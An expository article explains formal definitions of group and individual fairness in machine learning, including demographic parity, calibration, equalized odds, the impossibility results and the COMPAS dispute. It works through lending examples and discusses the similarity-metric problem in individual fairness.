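# Formal definitions of group and individual fairness in machine learning, and their trade-offs

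## Scores, decisions, demographic parity and calibration

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether models that help make decisions treat people justly, in particular people of different races, sexes or other groups that anti-discrimination law protects. Much of the field consists of mathematical conditions that a model either meets or fails. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers proposed competing ways to measure unfair discrimination, could not agree on one, and had mostly dropped the subject by the end of the 1970s. Interest returned around 2016 with a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. As Carey and Wu recount in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), critics showed that COMPAS failed one condition and other researchers found that it met a different one, and both groups had calculated correctly.

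### From features to a decision

A model's inputs are features (X), which are recorded facts about a person, such as income, debts and missed payments. The protected attribute (A) is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the decision should not unfairly depend. It may or may not be one of the features. The outcome (Y) is what the model is built to predict. Here, Y = 1 in lending means that the applicant would repay. In bail cases it means that the person would reoffend, and in medicine that the patient has the disease, so Y = 1 is not always the desirable outcome. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1.

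Nobody can observe Y in advance, so the model gives each person a score (R), a number meant to track the probability that Y = 1. US lenders, for example, use FICO credit scores to judge the risk of default. A threshold rule then turns scores into decisions (D) by giving everyone whose score is above a cutoff the positive decision, D = 1, and everyone else D = 0. Lowering the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other, because the lender rejects fewer people who would repay but approves more who would default.

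The confusion matrix sorts people into four cells by decision and outcome. The lending example below has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and group 2 is the disadvantaged one.

| | Group 1 (A = 1) | Group 2 (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (base rate) | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Approved, repays (true positive) | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, defaults (false positive) | 10 | 4 |
| Rejected, would have repaid (false negative) | 10 | 4 |
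| Rejected, would have defaulted (true negative) | 40 | 76 |
| Selection rate: share of all applicants approved | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| True positive rate: share of repayers approved | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate: share of defaulters approved | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Precision: share of approved applicants who repay | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |

This lender looks fair on some rows of the table and unfair on others. The two groups have the same true positive rate and precision, but their selection rates differ by 30 percentage points, and defaulters in group 1 get loans four times as often as defaulters in group 2. A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay. It could calculate selection rates immediately and precision once it knew which loans were repaid, but for the true and false positive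 rates it would have to estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

All of these rates are averages over a group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls conditions of this type "oblivious" because they depend only on how decisions (or scores), outcomes and group membership occur together, not on what the features mean or how the model works. An auditor can therefore check these conditions on a model whose workings are secret. However, as Carey and Wu put it, they give meaningful guarantees only to the "average" member of a group. Suppose two people in group 2 have the same income and payment history and both would repay, but the lender approves one and rejects the other. If the lender swapped the two decisions, no number in the table would change. Individual fairness applies to such pairs. It requires that people who are similar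 for the task get similar probabilities of each decision, so someone must first define what counts as similar.

### Blinding and redundant encoding

Keeping the protected attribute out of a model's inputs, known as blinding or "fairness through unawareness", does not remove the dependence on group membership, because other features carry the same information. This is called redundant encoding. A less basic problem is that blinding can itself do measurable harm.

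*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) points out that deleting a man's sex and whom he is interested in from his social media profile almost surely does not hide that he is gay. An informal study had found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends predict his own. In redlining, the best-known case in finance, lenders denied or limited services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents were poor or people of colour, and they needed only an address to do so. A model with months of someone's browsing history can pick up patterns that stand in for race or sex without anyone at the company intending harm or noticing.

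### Demographic parity

If inputs cannot be cleaned by deleting a column, one can put the condition on the decisions. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups:

Pr(D = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1)

The lender in the table fails, with 20 percent against 50 percent. In practice people allow some slack. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, use a ratio, which they generalise from the "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Their data set has disparate impact if

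Pr(D = 1 | A = 0) / Pr(D = 1 | A = 1) ≤ 0.8

In US law, a practice has disparate impact if it looks neutral but has widely different results for different groups. Business necessity can sometimes excuse it. In the table the ratio is 20/50 = 0.4. With 50 approvals in group 1, the lender would have to approve more than 40 people in group 2 to pass. The test is one-sided, so approving group 2 more often than group 1 never violates it. It also doesn't account for sample size. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) gives an example in which an employer selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The ratio is 0.75, which fails the test, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

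The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Supreme Court precedent still allows disparate-impact claims over jobs and housing, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ruled them out for credit from July 2026. Two organisations challenged that rule in court in October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

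What speaks for parity is, first of all, that it neutralises redundant encodings. It does not matter which features stand in for race if the decision that comes out at the end is statistically unrelated to race. Feldman and colleagues make the connection exact. Take the lender's decisions and use them to guess each applicant's group: "group 1" for everyone approved, "group 2" for everyone rejected. In the table this guess is wrong for 50 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 2. The average of the two, the balanced error rate, is 35 percent, where tossing a coin would give 50. With selection rates s1 and s0 for the two groups, the general formula is

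balanced error rate = (1 − s1 + s0) / 2

Under parity, s1 = s0 and the rate is exactly one half, so the decision reveals nothing about group membership. If s0 is at most 0.8 × s1, the rate is at most 1/2 − s0/8. Every decision that fails the 80 percent ratio therefore reveals group membership to a measurable degree.

Feldman and colleagues also prove the converse. If someone can predict group membership from the other features with an error that low, they can build a decision rule with disparate impact by approving whoever is predicted to be in group 1. Without access to the lender's model, an auditor can check whether disparate impact is possible by trying to predict A from the remaining features. If even a good classifier cannot do it, no decision based on those features alone will have disparate impact. The test is less useful when the lender approves very few people in group 2, because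 the bound then approaches 50 percent.

Demographic parity also needs no outcome data. A regulator can check it on the day the decisions go out, without waiting for loans to mature or guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Flaws in the recorded outcomes don't affect it either, which matters if those outcomes are a product of earlier discrimination.

The simplest way to enforce demographic parity is to set a separate cutoff for each group. Feldman and colleagues instead alter the features before training until they no longer predict group membership. They leave the outcomes unchanged and try to preserve as much of the remaining signal as possible. They also offer partial repairs, which preserve more accuracy but leave more disparity. Kamishima and colleagues penalize disparity during training, and report that accuracy falls as disparity does.

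One of the two main objections concerns how large that loss has to be. Hardt and colleagues point out that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. A lender who could foresee every outcome would approve only the people who will repay, 50 in group 1 and 20 in group 2. The ratio would be 0.4, as bad as before. To reach parity, this lender has to make mistakes on purpose. Approving 50 people in each group means lending to 30 people in group 2 who will default, while approving 20 in each means turning away 30 people in group 1 who would have repaid. At any rate in between, the two kinds of mistake still add up to 30. The lender in the table makes 28 mistakes with predictions that are good but far from perfect.

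This is a serious drawback if Y is trustworthy, but less clearly so if it isn't. Feldman and colleagues remark that lower accuracy may be the desired result if the original accuracy came from past discriminatory decisions.

The other objection is that parity constrains only how many members of a group get the positive decision, not which ones. Dwork and colleagues give three examples.

A decision rule can satisfy demographic parity and still select poorly. Suppose that in the protected group the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the reverse is true. An organisation that looks for talent among economics students can take equal shares of both groups and still select the less talented students from the protected group. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so hiding it from the organisation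 would not help.

In a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, someone selects unqualified members of a group in order to justify discrimination against it later. If the lender in the table raises approvals in group 2 to 50, a careful choice could include all 20 repayers, a random draw would include about ten, and a hostile choice would include none. Parity holds in every case, and the defaults then look like evidence against the group. Dwork and colleagues mention a variant in hiring, where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether the firms invite the strongest ones. Hardt and colleagues note that the same pattern arises without bad intent when there is little training data on one group, because the model then selects well in the other group and almost at random in this one.

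Demographic parity allows subset targeting, because parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. If group 2 consisted of 50 men and 50 women, a lender could match group 1's selection rate of 50 percent by approving every man and no woman. *Fairness Through Awareness* describes an advertiser who shows an advertisement to equal shares of both groups, but picks members of the protected group who are likely to want the product and outsiders who are very unlikely to. A click is then considerable evidence that someone belongs to the protected group, even though exposure to the advertisement satisfied parity.

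The three examples show that parity is not sufficient for fairness. Parity might still be one requirement among several, and Dwork and colleagues combine it with a requirement on individuals. The case of the perfect predictor is a stronger objection, because anyone who accepts that a perfect predictor is fair must conclude that parity is not necessary either.

### Calibration

Calibration brings the outcome back in. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have Y = 1 equally often in every group. For every value r of the score,

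Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1)

Suppose that 40 applicants in group 1 and 10 in group 2 have a score of 0.6. If 24 of the 40 and 6 of the 10 repay, the share who repay is 60 percent in both groups, so the score is calibrated at that value. Many authors also require this share to equal the score, as it does here. If only 4 of the 10 repaid, a score of 0.6 would mean a 60 percent chance of repayment in group 1 and a 40 percent chance in group 2, and a lender with a single cutoff would unknowingly hold group 1 to a stricter standard.

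Carey and Wu place calibration in a family of conditions called "sufficiency", which require that group membership add nothing to the prediction of Y once the score is known. Unlike demographic parity, calibration allows selection rates to differ between groups, and a perfect predictor satisfies it, but it is a weak guarantee on its own.

The lending decisions in the table have equal precision, but they are not calibrated when approval and rejection are treated as a score with two values. Among approved applicants, 80 percent repay in both groups. Among rejected applicants, 20 percent of group 1 (ten of 50) would have repaid, against 5 percent of group 2 (four of 80). Precision misses this difference because it covers only the people who got loans.

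A finer score behind the same decisions could still be calibrated. Suppose the model gave 0.8 to all the approved applicants, 0.2 to the rejected ones in group 1 and 0.05 to the rejected ones in group 2. Each score then matches the repayment rate of the people who received it, and a single cutoff of 0.5 for both groups reproduces the table. The false positive rates are still 20 percent and 5 percent, which illustrates a general conflict between calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ.

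## Equalized odds, equal opportunity and the conflict with calibration

Demographic parity forces even a lender with perfect foresight to make mistakes when base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues propose two conditions that avoid this, because they compare only people with the same outcome. *Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups:

Pr(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

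*Equal opportunity* requires this only for y = 1, where Y = 1 is the favourable outcome. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the chance for people who would default may differ between groups. The lender in the earlier table approves 80 percent of repayers in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. It fails equalized odds because it approves 20 percent of defaulters in group 1 and 5 percent in group 2.

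A perfect predictor satisfies both equalized odds and equal opportunity whatever the base rates, because its true positive rate is 100 percent and its false positive rate is zero in every group. A lender that approves everybody or nobody also satisfies both, so the conditions are useful only when combined with a goal such as profit. They also depend on recorded outcomes, which Hardt and colleagues warn may be unreliable or biased.

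### Adjusting a finished model

Hardt and colleagues enforce either condition after training, without retraining the model or looking inside it. Their method requires each person's score and group, and data on the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes.

The first step is to draw an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve for each group. Each point on the curve shows the false positive rate (horizontal axis) and true positive rate (vertical axis) at one cutoff. As the cutoff falls, the curve rises from the bottom left, where the lender approves nobody, to the top right, where the lender approves everybody. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

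The next step is to find points that all groups can reach. Equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point, but the curves may meet only at the two ends. The lender can solve this problem by setting two cutoffs for a group, approving everyone above the higher one, rejecting everyone below the lower one and drawing lots for the people in between. The group can then reach points under its curve as well as on it. All groups can reach the points that are on or under every curve, so the lowest curve at each false positive rate limits the true positive rate they can share.

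Finally, the lender assigns a cost to each kind of mistake and chooses the remaining point with the lowest cost. Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because it only requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, shown by the height on the graph. One cutoff per group is enough, without randomization, and the lender looks for the true positive rate that gives the lowest cost.

Suppose the lender in the table keeps its decisions for group 1 and can adjust those for group 2 using only the original yes/no decisions. It can reach equalized odds by rejecting a random 4 percent of the people it had approved in group 2 and approving a random 16 percent of those it had rejected. On average, 16 of the group's 20 repayers still get loans, but the number of defaulters with loans rises from 4 to 16. This makes the decisions for group 2 as inaccurate as those for group 1, without benefiting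 anyone in group 1.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, found the same pattern in data on income and reoffending. They measured how well decisions separate the two outcomes by subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate. On three datasets, each split at random ten times, exact equalized odds lowered this measure only for the group that was easier to predict.

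### What the conditions cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues applied their procedure to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. Y = 1 meant a person did not fall 90 days behind on any debt over the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender makes money on people whose chance of Y = 1 is above 82 percent, so approving a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as rejecting a repayer.

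| Rule | Cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, at the score where 82 percent of the group do not default | 100% |
| Race blind | The same for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, for equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group, with lots in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, for equal selection rates | 69.8% |

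With a single cutoff, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed the gap. The scores were most accurate for white people. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much profit as equal opportunity because it does not let the lender use that extra accuracy. It also made lending more cautious, so people in every group who would repay found it slightly harder to get a loan.

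The profit shares are illustrations, not estimates of what a real lender would lose. At the cutoff in the study, 18 percent of people default on some account, but only about 2 percent default on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between the two conditions more clearly.

Hardt, Price and Srebro defend the costs of these criteria to the lender as an incentive to collect better data. A lender that only maximises profit may decide that predicting well for a small group is not worth the expense, and creditworthy members of that group then go without loans. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group, so it loses money on extra defaults until it finds better data. The incentive is stronger under equalized odds, because poor predictions for one small group limit the lender's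 accuracy in every group. However, the argument assumes that better data exist and that the lender would rather pay for them than lend less.

### Different causes, identical statistics

These tests cannot prove that a model is fair or unfair. Hardt and colleagues show this with two causal stories, which might be applied to lending as follows.

In one scenario, repayment is correlated with group membership, and an applicant's financial record depends only on whether that person will repay. The most accurate score combines the record with extra points for belonging to the group that repays more often, which looks like profiling. A score based on the record alone satisfies equalized odds.

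In the other story, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is wealth itself. This score does not look directly discriminatory, but it fails equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to subtract points from members of the wealthier group, which is a form of affirmative action.

Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that group, outcome, the most accurate score and the equalized-odds score have exactly the same joint distribution in both stories. Any test that uses only these quantities must have the same result for the most accurate score in both, even though that score seems unfair in one story and acceptable in the other. Access to the features doesn't help unless someone also knows what causes what. In a related result, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the features have different distributions in two groups,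 a model that passes any finite list of group tests will still fail some other group test.

In both stories, the most accurate score is calibrated but fails equalized odds, and the score that satisfies equalized odds is not calibrated. The same conflict arises whenever base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect.

### Deriving the conflict

For yes/no decisions, the counterpart of calibration is equal precision (PPV, for positive predictive value). In a group with base rate p, true positives make up p × TPR of the group and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the ratio of false to true positives, which is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017) uses in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

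FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the lending table, precision and the true positive rate are 80 percent in both groups. Group 1 has a base rate of p = 0.5, so its false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent. Group 2 has p = 0.2, so its false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5 percent. Raising group 2's false positive rate to 20 percent without changing its true positive rate means approving 16 defaulters alongside 16 repayers, which lowers precision from 80 to 50 percent. All three measures can be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the decisions produce no false positives (or no true positives).

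Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove the corresponding result for scores. They require the stricter form of calibration, in which each score equals the share of people with that score who have Y = 1. They also require the two groups to have the same average score, x, among people with Y = 0 and the same average score, y, among people with Y = 1. These last two requirements extend equalized odds from decisions to scores.

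The proof takes two steps. Calibration makes the sum of the scores in a group equal to the number of people with Y = 1, so the average score equals the base rate p. The average score is also a weighted average of x and y, so in each group

(1 − p)x + py = p

If the base rates are equal, the two groups have the same equation, and many values of x and y solve it. If the base rates differ, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

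The calibrated score from the end of the previous section, with values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05, shows what happens otherwise. Repayers average nearly the same score in both groups, 0.68 in group 1 and 0.65 in group 2, but defaulters average 0.32 in group 1 and only 0.09 in group 2.

The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human judgement as much as to algorithms. Demographic parity does not avoid the problem, because it also conflicts with calibration and with equalized odds. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, researchers studying educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1970s.

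### The COMPAS dispute

The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as "higher risk". Here Y = 1 means a new arrest within two years, and the "positive" decision is the higher-risk label, which is bad for the defendant. These are the results by race from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with base rates and selection rates calculated from its counts:

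| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| Not arrested again, but labelled higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Arrested again, but labelled low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Labelled higher risk and arrested again (precision) | 63% | 59% |

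ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that precision was about equal for both races, and other critics of the investigation showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova found in the same data that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and that its precision was similar for both races at ProPublica's cutoff and above. But the error rates were unequal at every cutoff, so raising ProPublica's cutoff, which some critics had called too low, did not remove the gap.

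The identity implies that much of the gap in false positive rates was unavoidable. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27 percent, still far below the 45 percent for Black defendants. No adjustment could have met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's criteria exactly while the base rates differed and the predictions were this inaccurate.

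The unequal error rates can still harm defendants. Suppose a court gives everyone labelled higher risk the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Chouldechova proves that the average difference in sentence between two groups is then the permitted range multiplied by the difference in how often they get the label. If the range is 12 months, Black defendants who would not be arrested again serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not be. ProPublica made a similar point in its answer to Northpointe, saying that the tool may serve judges well but looks very different to defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

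*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in building its dataset that raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error affects the base rates and precision in the table, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its case.

### What calibration still allows

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibrated scores can still satisfy one relaxed form of equalized odds. Groups can have equal average scores among people with Y = 0, equal average scores among people with Y = 1, or an equal weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Satisfying any two different conditions of this type again requires perfect prediction.

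Their method makes the scores less informative for the group with the smaller error. It replaces the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated. In the lending example, giving a random sixth of group 1 a score of 0.5 lowers its repayers' average from 0.68 to 0.65, the same as in group 2. But it also raises the average score of group 1's defaulters from 0.32 to 0.35, further from the 0.09 in group 2.

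Equalising the scores of defaulters instead is impossible. Even if everyone in group 2 had the base rate of 0.2 as their score, its defaulters would average only 0.2, well short of 0.32. Pleiss and colleagues met the same obstacle when they tried to equalise false positives in the COMPAS data. On income data they could equalise false negatives between men and women, but the gap in false positives grew. The method did little harm only on heart disease data, where the groups were already nearly equal on the chosen measure. They conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to seek a weak version of both. They also doubt that people would accept a method that ignores available information about randomly chosen patients or defendants.

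A system can also satisfy the two requirements at different stages, because calibration applies to scores and equalized odds can apply to decisions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) credits Reich and Vijaykumar with showing that a calibrated score can be used to make decisions with equal error rates. Loan officers, for example, would then see accurate probabilities, but the same score could lead to different decisions in different groups, and the precision of those decisions would still differ between groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) instead turns calibrated scores into decisions with equal precision. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the gap in precision between groups is at most twice the largest calibration error.

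### When the criteria need hold only approximately

Few regulators would insist on rates that are equal to the last decimal. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores which nearly satisfy all their conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and the arithmetic of their proof gives a sense of scale. With calibrated scores, the average scores of people with Y = 0 or of people with Y = 1 must differ between the groups by at least

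(difference in base rates) × (1 − (y − x))

where x and y are the two average scores in either group. In the lending example, group 1 gives 0.3 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.19, and the larger of the actual gaps is 0.23. If base rates differed by only ten points and y − x were 0.5, the minimum would be 0.05. The conflict therefore shrinks as base rates converge and as predictions improve.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the impossibility theorems matter less in practice than many people assume. They find that if small differences between groups are allowed, many possible models have similar false positive rates, false negative rates and precision across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this. Such models were often easier to find when there were few loans or places to give out.

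Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that the analysis assumes someone can build a classifier with any desired pattern of decisions. They start instead from a trained model and use its ROC curves to find the rates each group can actually reach. They search for the most accurate combination of these rates within the chosen margins, then change as few decisions as they can to achieve it, partly at random. On COMPAS and on US census income data, their method approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision together, and lost little more accuracy than the margins required.

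For demographic parity and equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola calculate the smallest margins that any method could achieve. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

in each group. Here better predictions make the conflict worse, whereas they ease the conflict with calibration. For COMPAS the minimum is about 3.5 percentage points, because its predictions are weak and the base rates differ by only 12 points. The actual gaps add up to about 45 points, so most of the disparity on these two criteria was not mathematically necessary, although removing it would have meant treating defendants with the same score differently by race.

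All these results treat base rates as fixed, but people may change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that, when they do, some rules can equalize both error rates and precision across groups, even if the groups face quite different costs. Chouldechova's identity still holds, so such a rule must either make the base rates equal or produce no false positives.

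## Individual fairness and the similarity metric

Where the group conditions constrain averages, Dwork and colleagues define individual fairness as a condition on every pair of people.

### The Lipschitz condition

Their classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution over decisions, Mx, instead of a fixed decision. In lending, this is simply a probability of approval. A metric d states how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 (alike) to 1 (completely different). The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair x and y,

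D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D is the statistical distance between two distributions, which is half the sum, over all decisions, of the absolute differences in probability. For yes/no decisions, it equals the difference between the two approval probabilities. Mathematicians call this kind of rule a Lipschitz condition.

Suppose each applicant has a qualification score from 0 to 1, and d is the difference between two scores. If someone at 0.70 has a 0.90 probability of approval, someone at 0.65 must have a probability between 0.85 and 0.95. A hard cutoff at 0.68 breaks this rule because it approves the first applicant and rejects the second, so their probabilities differ by 1 when the metric allows a difference of at most 0.05. Any cutoff has this problem if applicants on either side of it have similar scores. The classifier is therefore randomised, so that the probability of approval can rise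 gradually with the score.

Dwork and colleagues also offer a version of D based on ratios, which suits metrics with no upper limit. Under this version, the probability of any decision for x may be at most e^d times its probability for y. The condition then generalises differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data that requires databases differing in one record to produce similar answers.

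### Minimising loss under the constraint

Giving everyone the same probability of approval always satisfies the condition, so the decision maker also needs a goal. It states a loss L for each person and decision, and then chooses the approval probabilities p that

minimise the average of p(x) × L(x, approve) + (1 − p(x)) × L(x, reject)

subject to p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y, and 0 ≤ p(x) ≤ 1

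This is a linear program, because the loss and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknown probabilities. Computers solve such problems efficiently, although the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of people.

Suppose a lender has two applicants whose chances of repaying are 0.7 and 0.4, and the metric defines their distance as the difference, 0.3. The lender gains one unit on a repaid loan and loses one on a default, so it expects to gain 0.4 from the first applicant and lose 0.2 on the second. Without a fairness constraint, it would approve only the first and expect to gain 0.4. If the two approval probabilities can differ by at most 0.3, its best choice is to approve the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.7, for an expected gain of 0.26. If the metric put the same applicants 0.6 apart, the second probability would fall to 0.4 and the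 expected gain would rise to 0.32. The choice of scale for the metric therefore affects how much expected gain the lender gives up to satisfy the constraint.

The proposal assumes that the decision maker may not be trustworthy. In the paper's main example, an advertising network holds the data and enforces the constraint, while a credit card company only states which advertisements it would like each person to see. The company cannot favour one of two similar people, so it cannot deliberately pick the weakest members of a group as it could under demographic parity. It also cannot undo the guarantee by processing the outcomes further, as long as it uses no other information about the people.

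### When individual fairness yields demographic parity

Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in approval rates an individually fair classifier can produce between two groups equals the *Earthmover distance* between them, provided no two people are more than 1 apart. Each group is like a pile of earth spread over the possible kinds of people, and the Earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels.

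If everyone in one group has a score of 0.4 and everyone in the other has a score of 0.6, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.2. The gap in approval rates can then be at most 0.2, which it reaches if, for instance, each person's probability of approval equals their score.

One half of the proof pairs each member of one group with a member of the other. Within each pair, the approval probabilities differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the group averages differ by at most the average distance within pairs. The smallest such average over all pairings is the Earthmover distance, which therefore bounds the difference between the groups. The other half uses linear programming duality to show that some fair classifier reaches this bound.

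Individual fairness therefore guarantees near-parity between two groups with almost identical distributions, whatever the decision maker wants. It permits a large gap, but does not require one, when the distributions are far apart. In the earlier lending table, 50 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 2 would repay. If the metric places repayers at distance 1 from defaulters and treats people with the same outcome as identical, the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.3, the same as the gap that a perfect predictor produces.

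### Fair affirmative action

Sometimes a society wants parity between two groups even though the metric places them far apart. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a protected group. The metric divides all 1,000 into two clusters by credit record, with distance 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. The cluster with weaker credit records contains 90 of the 100 protected people and 90 of the 900 others. A lender shows the stronger cluster a good loan offer and the weaker cluster a worse one.

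This satisfies individual fairness, but a hostile lender could abuse it by replacing the worse offer with a message designed to repel customers, driving away 90 percent of the protected group but only 10 percent of everyone else. Requiring exact parity as well would prevent this, but the lender could then satisfy both conditions here only by giving everyone the same chance of seeing the good offer, which would eliminate all useful distinctions between customers.

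Dwork and colleagues impose parity, keep the similarity constraint within each group, and relax it between groups. They first match each protected person to a probability distribution over the other group. The matching must spread the protected group evenly over the other group, keep matched people as similar as possible, and give similar protected people similar distributions. They then solve the linear program for the other group only, adjusting the losses to include those of the protected people matched to it. Each protected person receives the treatment of someone drawn at random from their distribution.

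In the example, the ten protected people with strong records are matched to others with strong records. The 90 protected people with weak records are matched to strong records with probability 8/9 and to weak ones with probability 1/9. Both groups now see the good offer 90 percent of the time. This disadvantages the 90 unprotected people with weak records, who never see the offer, while protected people with the same records see it 89 percent of the time.

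Dropping the constraint between groups would also allow parity, but the lender could then choose the wrong members of the protected group. Minimising the distance moved discourages this. One could instead change the metric so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. The rationale is that the original metric misses potential left undeveloped because of unequal access to resources.

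### The metric problem

The choice of the metric d determines most of what the Lipschitz condition requires. If people with the same outcome are at distance 0, all repayers must have the same chance of a loan, and so must all defaulters, which satisfies equalized odds. If everyone is at distance 0, the result satisfies demographic parity. If distance is the difference in predicted risk, equally risky people must be treated alike. People who disagree about which of these is fair could all accept the Lipschitz condition and still disagree about d.

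Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They respond that institutions already use metrics, such as credit scores and the formulas that combine grades and test results for college admission, and argue that these should be public. A regulator might impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation might propose it. The metric would be society's best current approximation, open to discussion and continual refinement.

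No regulator in the United States has taken up this role. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) report in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* that no state or federal statute or regulation has put individual fairness into operation. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) write in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that individual fairness also remains rarer in practice than group fairness because similarity is hard to specify.

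Some philosophers doubt that engineering a better metric would help. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that a metric requires prior moral judgments, so individual fairness cannot define fairness. He adds that no metric is possible for many tasks, because the values involved cannot be measured on one scale. His simplest counterexample is a college admissions system that recommends rejecting everybody. It treats similar people similarly, yet he thinks applicants who would have succeeded can rightly complain.

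The counterexample is less damaging to individual fairness as a constraint, since Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that treating everyone the same always satisfies it and rely on the decision maker's goal to rule that out. The point about prior moral judgments is harder to answer, because someone still has to make those judgments, though making the metric public at least lets people contest them.

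*Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) shows that when people want different things, requiring similar outcomes for similar people can leave members of a protected group with outcomes they like less.

### Learning the metric from people

When the metric is too hard to write down, it may be possible to infer it from people's judgments. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) approximates it by asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions. The arbiter must know the field and be free of explicit bias. Other methods require less from people. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) uses only judgments about which people are equally deserving, for a small sample of pairs. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) uses no metric and lets people state that one person should be treated at least as well as another.

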